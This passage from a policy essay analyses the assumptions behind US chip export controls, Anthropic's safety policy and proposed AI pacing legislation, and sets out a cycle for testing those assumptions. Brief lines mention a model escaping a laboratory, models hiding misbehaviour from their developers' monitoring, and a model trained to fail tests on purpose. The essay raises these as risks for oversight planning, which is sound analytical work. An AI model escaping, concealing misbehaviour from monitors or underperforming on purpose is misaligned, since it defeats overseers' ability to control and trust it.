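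The government has tightened the rules several times to close gaps. In 2022 it restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the H800 for China, with slower connections, and DeepSeek used it to train the model on which it built R1. The government restricted the H800 in October 2023. It has also loosened the controls at times. It blocked sales of the H20, another chip designed for China, in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. Because the policy kept changing, China's progress since 2022 is not a clean test of it.

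### Rented chips, borrowed answers and Huawei

A Chinese company could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time on them in an overseas data centre. In September 2024, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

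The rule matters because some Chinese developers depend on rented chips. Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the forecast is right, the controls had been missing a large part of the computing power they were meant to limit, and they can still set Chinese developers back considerably once they cover it.

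Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, challenges the second step because the imitator gets some of the benefit without buying the chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

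Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials reportedly said in its defence, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

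If distillation is the main cause, tighter chip controls will achieve little until American companies can stop others from collecting their models' answers in bulk. A developer that depends on distillation will also find it hard to overtake the models it copies, so the premise may still hold if the aim is to be first, even if it fails when the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of China.

The controls have held up better on Chinese manufacturing. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compared a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

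DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This shows that Chinese companies can run a model for customers on Chinese chips, but not that they can train a leading model on them, which is harder and matters more for the controls.

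### Do the controls work?

Amodei is among the best-known defenders of the export controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that DeepSeek's success fitted the normal fall in training costs, and that the controls would matter more once the best models needed millions of chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had cost American companies sales and encouraged Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Neither man is neutral, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and Huang's wants to sell to them.

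Huang and Amodei are also using different standards. Huang's argument is damaging if the policy was meant to keep China dependent on American technology, while Amodei's is persuasive if it was meant to slow Chinese developers down. A government that never specified how much delay it wanted, or by when, lets each side choose the standard that suits it.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a shortage of chips might cause. Suppose a developer has a fraction c of its rival's computing power, and better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of f each year. If both developers learn the new methods at the same time, and the weaker one's computing power does not grow, it will match the rival's current model after

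lag = log(1/c) / log(f) years

If c is 7%, the developer has to wait for a 14-fold improvement. That takes about 2.4 years at the slow end of the range Barnett cites (f = 3) and about eight months at the fast end (f = 60), so the shortage could be a serious handicap or a modest one.

Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind, which is less than either figure. Rented chips and distillation could explain the difference, or the comparison itself could be misleading, since two data centres may be a poor guide to what each country's developers can use for a single model. The small gap in capability does not prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy whatever they wanted.

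The evidence suggests that the controls have left China short of computing power and have probably slowed its developers, but have not kept Chinese models far behind. A strategy that needs a lead of several years should not rely on the controls.

### Repair, replace or drop

The table compares what happened to the main assumptions in each programme.

| Assumption | Who exposed the problem | Time until the response | Response |
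|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: thresholds will create consensus | Anthropic, through its own tests | 29 months after the policy began | Replaced with regular Risk Reports |
| Anthropic: governments will help by the time one company cannot cope | Anthropic | 29 months after the policy began | Dropped as a basis for promises, though Anthropic still argues for new laws |
| Anthropic: one company can meet the highest security standards | RAND, then Anthropic | 21 months after RAND's report | Dropped as a promise and kept as advice to the industry |
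| Chips: Chinese developers cannot use advanced chips abroad | Chinese companies that rented them | About four years after the first controls | Repaired by the November 2026 rule |
| Chips: less computing power means less capable models | Chinese companies that used distillation, according to US agencies | Four years on, still in dispute | Kept, while officials try to restrict distillation separately |
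| Chips: Chinese manufacturers cannot fill the gap | Nobody so far; Epoch AI's estimate supports it | None needed yet | Kept |

Anthropic checked its own assumptions and then decided what to do about them. Critics had called a voluntary pause unrealistic from early on, but the company chose when to reconsider its promise. The assumptions behind the chip controls were tested much harder, because Chinese companies stood to profit from every gap and looked for them. Outside researchers could also estimate computing power from the size of data centres, but only Anthropic knew how hard its staff had found it to classify a model.

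Despite these differences, both programmes were slow to respond to problems that people already knew about. RAND's finding was public for 21 months before Anthropic changed its promise. More than two years passed between the House vote on rented chips and the new rule. Neither programme had a register with an owner who had to respond when evidence against an assumption appeared.

Who bore the burden of acting on each assumption probably influenced the response. Anthropic would have borne most of the burden of a pause, and it dropped the promise. Much of the burden of the chip controls falls on Nvidia and its Chinese customers, so officials could keep the premise and add another rule. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*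 (2026).

A company that drops a premise as soon as it becomes burdensome may give up just before governments start to act, while a government that keeps repairing a premise with new rules may never ask whether computing power still limits capability enough to justify the effort. Officials can use the November rule to test this, with Moonshot's forecast as a signpost. If Moonshot loses its rented chips and still releases its next two major models six months apart, officials should doubt the premise before they write another rule to protect it.

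## How can a programme combine the methods?

A programme could combine the methods into a cycle in which it tests each important assumption and uses each result to make a decision. This could let it respond to failing assumptions faster than Anthropic and the US government did. Nobody has tested the whole cycle, although some evidence supports several of its parts.

### A working cycle

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
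|---|---|---|
| Write the register | The strategy's owner drafts it, and an independent red team adds what the owner left out | A list of assumptions, each with a condition that would show it to be false |
| Rank the assumptions | The minister or board, after hearing from both | A short list of assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable |
| Test each one on the short list | Specialists run the cheapest test that could refute it, and a reviewer with no stake in the strategy judges the result | A grade for the evidence |
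| Set signposts | Planners choose them, and a named official watches them | An observation tied to a decision |
| Decide | The minister or board | A decision to keep, change or drop the strategy, with reasons |
| Review | The official reports that a signpost has been crossed, and the reviewer confirms it | A corrected register and a new decision |

For the licensing rule, the drafters would write down their assumption that no model trained below the threshold is dangerous. They would also commit to a result that would refute it, such as any one of 20 models just below the threshold passing the virology test. They need to do this before the evaluators start, because otherwise they could dismiss a passing model as an exception and keep the threshold.

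The strategy's owner knows it best and should write the first draft of the register and respond to the findings. But the owner has too much at stake to judge those findings, as Anthropic did when it judged its own models under its old policy. Janssen considers a review compromised if the same party both argues for the strategy and challenges it. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues do not want forecasters to work for the organisations whose futures they predict. A small regulator that cannot afford an outside reviewer could arrange with another agency to judge each other's tests.

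### Matching an assumption to a test

| What the assumption is about | Where to start | Example from the licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Evaluation | No model below the threshold can match trained virologists |
| How well something is protected | Security testing | A hostile state cannot copy a licensed model's weights |
| What an organisation does | Audit | Developers report their computing power accurately |
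| How rivals or companies will react | Game | Developers will not move abroad |
| Effects over many years | Scenarios and signposts | The computing power needed for a dangerous model will stay above the threshold |

Before paying for any of these methods, officials should check whether somebody has already refuted the assumption. An afternoon's reading would have shown the drafters that developers can reach dangerous capabilities without a large training run. Officials should also split any assumption that falls into two rows. For example, "Licensed models are safe from misuse" combines the claim that the model's safeguards work, which security testers can check by attacking them, with the claim that the company keeps them switched on, which an auditor can check.

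A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Let p be the chance that it does, L the loss that the change would avoid, and c the cost of the test, including any delay. The test is worth running when

p × L > c

Suppose evaluating the 20 models costs £2 million and has a 10% chance (p) of persuading officials to lower the threshold, which would avoid £100 million of harm (L). The expected benefit is £10 million, so the evaluation is worth doing. A £4 million review with a 2% chance of leading to the same change would not be, because its expected benefit is only £2 million. Officials will have to guess p and L, but if they write down what they would do after each possible result and the answer is always the same, they will know that p is zero.

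Some assumptions can't be tested without a lot of time or money. Officials then have to rely on signposts and hedging actions, and they should mark these assumptions as untested in the register, because readers could easily mistake them for assumptions that passed a test.

### What existing frameworks include and leave out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", the organisation documents its assumptions about an AI system's purposes, uses and risks. Under "measure", people who did not build the system help assess it. Under "manage", the organisation decides whether to go ahead with the system.

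Those functions cover much of the cycle, but they are designed for an AI system rather than a strategy. A licensing office could use them to decide whether its staff should rely on a chatbot, but they include no procedure for checking whether a compute threshold catches dangerous models.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk, estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. They also reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. The tiers work like signposts. But a developer's register would cover only its own models and safeguards. The EU's legislators and officials are responsible for the assumption that 10^25 operations is the right place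 for the AI Act's threshold, and no developer has to test it.

Yearly reviews may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will come too late if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a different omission in companies' safety policies. The policies concentrate on preventing harm, and each trigger applies within one company and to one type of hazard. They contain no agreed response to a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, or to a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory. In such a crisis, the developer, the cloud provider and the government might be discussing for the first time who does what.

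Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. In the case of the escaped model, the developer might expect the cloud provider to shut down the computers, while the provider might plan to wait for a court order. The authority could spot the mismatch before anyone needed the plans.

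The registry would test the assumption, unstated in most safety policies, that other organisations will do their part. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which players who wanted to cooperate still stopped contributing to a common fund when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay. Seeing each other's plans might help, but a company could file an impressive plan and ignore it, so Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. No government has tried the registry. It would record responses rather than the premises of a strategy, so a programme would still need its own register of those premises.

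Mengesha also says the companies' policies firmly commit them to halt when safeguards are missing. But in February Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause, which shows why someone has to keep checking what other organisations have promised.

### How close are RAND's two triggers?

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, propose that governments set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed advanced AI was far off would need to revise that assumption.

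The first trigger is probably months away on test tasks and further off in ordinary work. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about 1.6 more doublings, which is a little over six months at one doubling every four months. That estimate is for tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate. If real work lags by the factor of 33 that Naam calculated for OpenAI, the lag would add about five doublings, or 20 months, and move the date from mid-2027 to early 2029. Officials who adopt this trigger should therefore specify the kind of project and the success rate in advance.

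The second trigger may be closer, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well. Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down Now Says Slowing Down Could Backfire* repeats company figures that AI now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, and that a typical engineer merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a sceptic, Giansiracusa, who thinks such evidence shows the technology is helpful and gives no cause for alarm.

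METR's estimate of research speed is more informative. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports. Suppose AI does a share a of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

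1 / (1 − a)

If the automated share, a, were 80%, the factor would be five. A factor of nearly two implies that a is just under half, which is very close to RAND's trigger. This estimate is rough because AI may also help people with the work they still do, in which case the true share is smaller, or a shortage of computing power may be holding research back, in which case it is larger.

A cautious government should treat the second trigger as close enough to start its review now. The licensing office would need to ask how fast developers will find cheaper training methods once AI does much of the searching, and whether it can still take six months to lower the threshold. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track automation but may be reluctant to publish figures that could help a competitor or attract a regulator's attention. They suggest an agreement, arranged by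 the industry or the government, on what to measure and share.

### An illustration: making new models wait

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, he published an outline for US legislation on frontier AI. Its most novel feature is a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

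The register below is an illustration. Neither Amodei nor Congress has drawn one up, and the tests are suggestions.

| Assumption | Cheapest useful test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can tell when a model is "significantly" more capable | Evaluation: three teams separately classify ten past models | The teams disagree about several of them |
| Companies will keep the new model out of capability research | Audit: outsiders check usage logs from a voluntary wait | Staff used the model, or its outputs, for that research |
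| Nobody can steal the model and skip the wait | Security testing | Testers copy the weights |
| Companies will not find a way around the rule | Game: experienced developers play against the draft law | They make many small upgrades, none of them "significant" |
| The wait buys a useful delay | Forecasts from several independent models of AI progress | The delay is shorter than safety teams say they need |
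| The United States can afford the delay | Evaluation of the best Chinese models, then a game | The American lead is shorter than the delay |
| The law will not shut out smaller companies | A count of the companies that the draft law covers, with their costs | It covers companies far from the frontier |
| Good choices can make the risk from AI very small | No cheap test; scenarios and signposts | Serious failures increase despite better safeguards |

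A trial of the second assumption has already begun, because Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the company allows safety and security work during that time. An auditor would need to examine that exception closely, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. According to The Straits Times, the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90 because of competitive and investor pressure. If that is right, the short wait is evidence for Amodei's view that the rule has to be law.

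The length of the delay is hard to estimate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. But the total delay is this long only if research stops during each wait, and developers could keep working with the previous model.

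Researchers at the AI Futures Project modelled this and got much smaller numbers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this adds only two or three days of delay, because other research continues.

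These figures are medians of wide ranges from one model, and Lifland wants a stronger slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers challenge the core assumptions of influential models like this one and compare the models' predictions with events. This test would take few resources and have a good chance of affecting the decision, since a two-month delay and an 18-month delay would justify very different laws.

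A two-month delay seems short enough to preserve the American lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Amodei wants the United States to seek such coordination while keeping its export controls. They disagree about whether a domestic law could achieve most of the reduction in risk without China's cooperation.

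David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the large companies they are supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

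According to Parekh, Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier. If the law keeps that limit, a business that adapts a small model will have nothing to pay, and this part of the objection fails. The objection could still hold for a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Narrow coverage could also leave out smaller models that people can download and strip of safeguards, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates. But covering more of those models would strengthen Sacks's objection. Legislators could learn a lot by listing 50 real companies and working out what each would owe under two or three drafts of the law.

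Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also has a rival premise, that product liability rather than an approval system should discipline AI companies. Amodei wants both. Liability works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes and a court can identify who caused it. Neither is likely after a very large catastrophe, so Amodei has the better argument, at least for the worst risks.

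Much of Amodei's case against a general pause depends on the last assumption in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it, and on Janssen's scale it would rate "asserted". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no observation that would change its mind. A legislature could ask for one, such as a finding by outside evaluators that two successive models had hidden serious misbehaviour that the company's own monitoring missed.

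The illustration suggests two changes to the plan. The agency should be able to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, in case the American lead shrinks. The law should also require a first review after two waits. By then, auditors would have records from several companies, and legislators could compare the delay they expected with the actual delay.

### What the cycle costs

Testing takes time, and circumstances may change before it is finished. At the current pace, AI would be able to complete tasks almost three times as long at the end of a six-month review as at the start. Governments can avoid some of this delay by adopting a measure they can easily reverse and testing its assumptions while it is in force. For example, they could start by setting the waiting period at 30 days.

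Most decisions do not warrant the full cycle or Janssen's full board procedure. A ministry could apply the cycle only to decisions that are expensive, hard to undo or likely to affect many people, and use a half-hour key assumptions check for everything else.

Reviews can also continue for years without changing anything. Mengesha warns that signposts need constant money and attention, and without them become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. False alarms are also harmful, because officials who have responded to several will want to relax the standard. A programme should keep a record of what each review changed. If a useful review has a 20% chance of changing a decision, ten in a row will change nothing about 11% of the time. A run that long is therefore a reason to investigate the process, but not proof that it has failed. The programme can test the process by putting a false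 assumption in a practice register and seeing whether the reviewers find it.

Cost aside, managers may resist the whole arrangement because of its written triggers. Mengesha points out that these triggers expose trade-offs and reduce an organisation's freedom to respond as it likes, and that this freedom is valuable when competitors are close.

Secrecy is the hardest drawback to reduce. Mengesha would let many people see the registry's scenarios but restrict the plans to the organisations involved. Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence on how fast its research was moving. Both restrictions have reasonable grounds, but they prevent outsiders from telling a careful review from a lenient one. A programme could publish each assumption, its grade, what would refute it and the reviewer's name, and give the evidence to a second reviewer whom the first did not choose. It should probably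 keep the exact test questions private, because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail.
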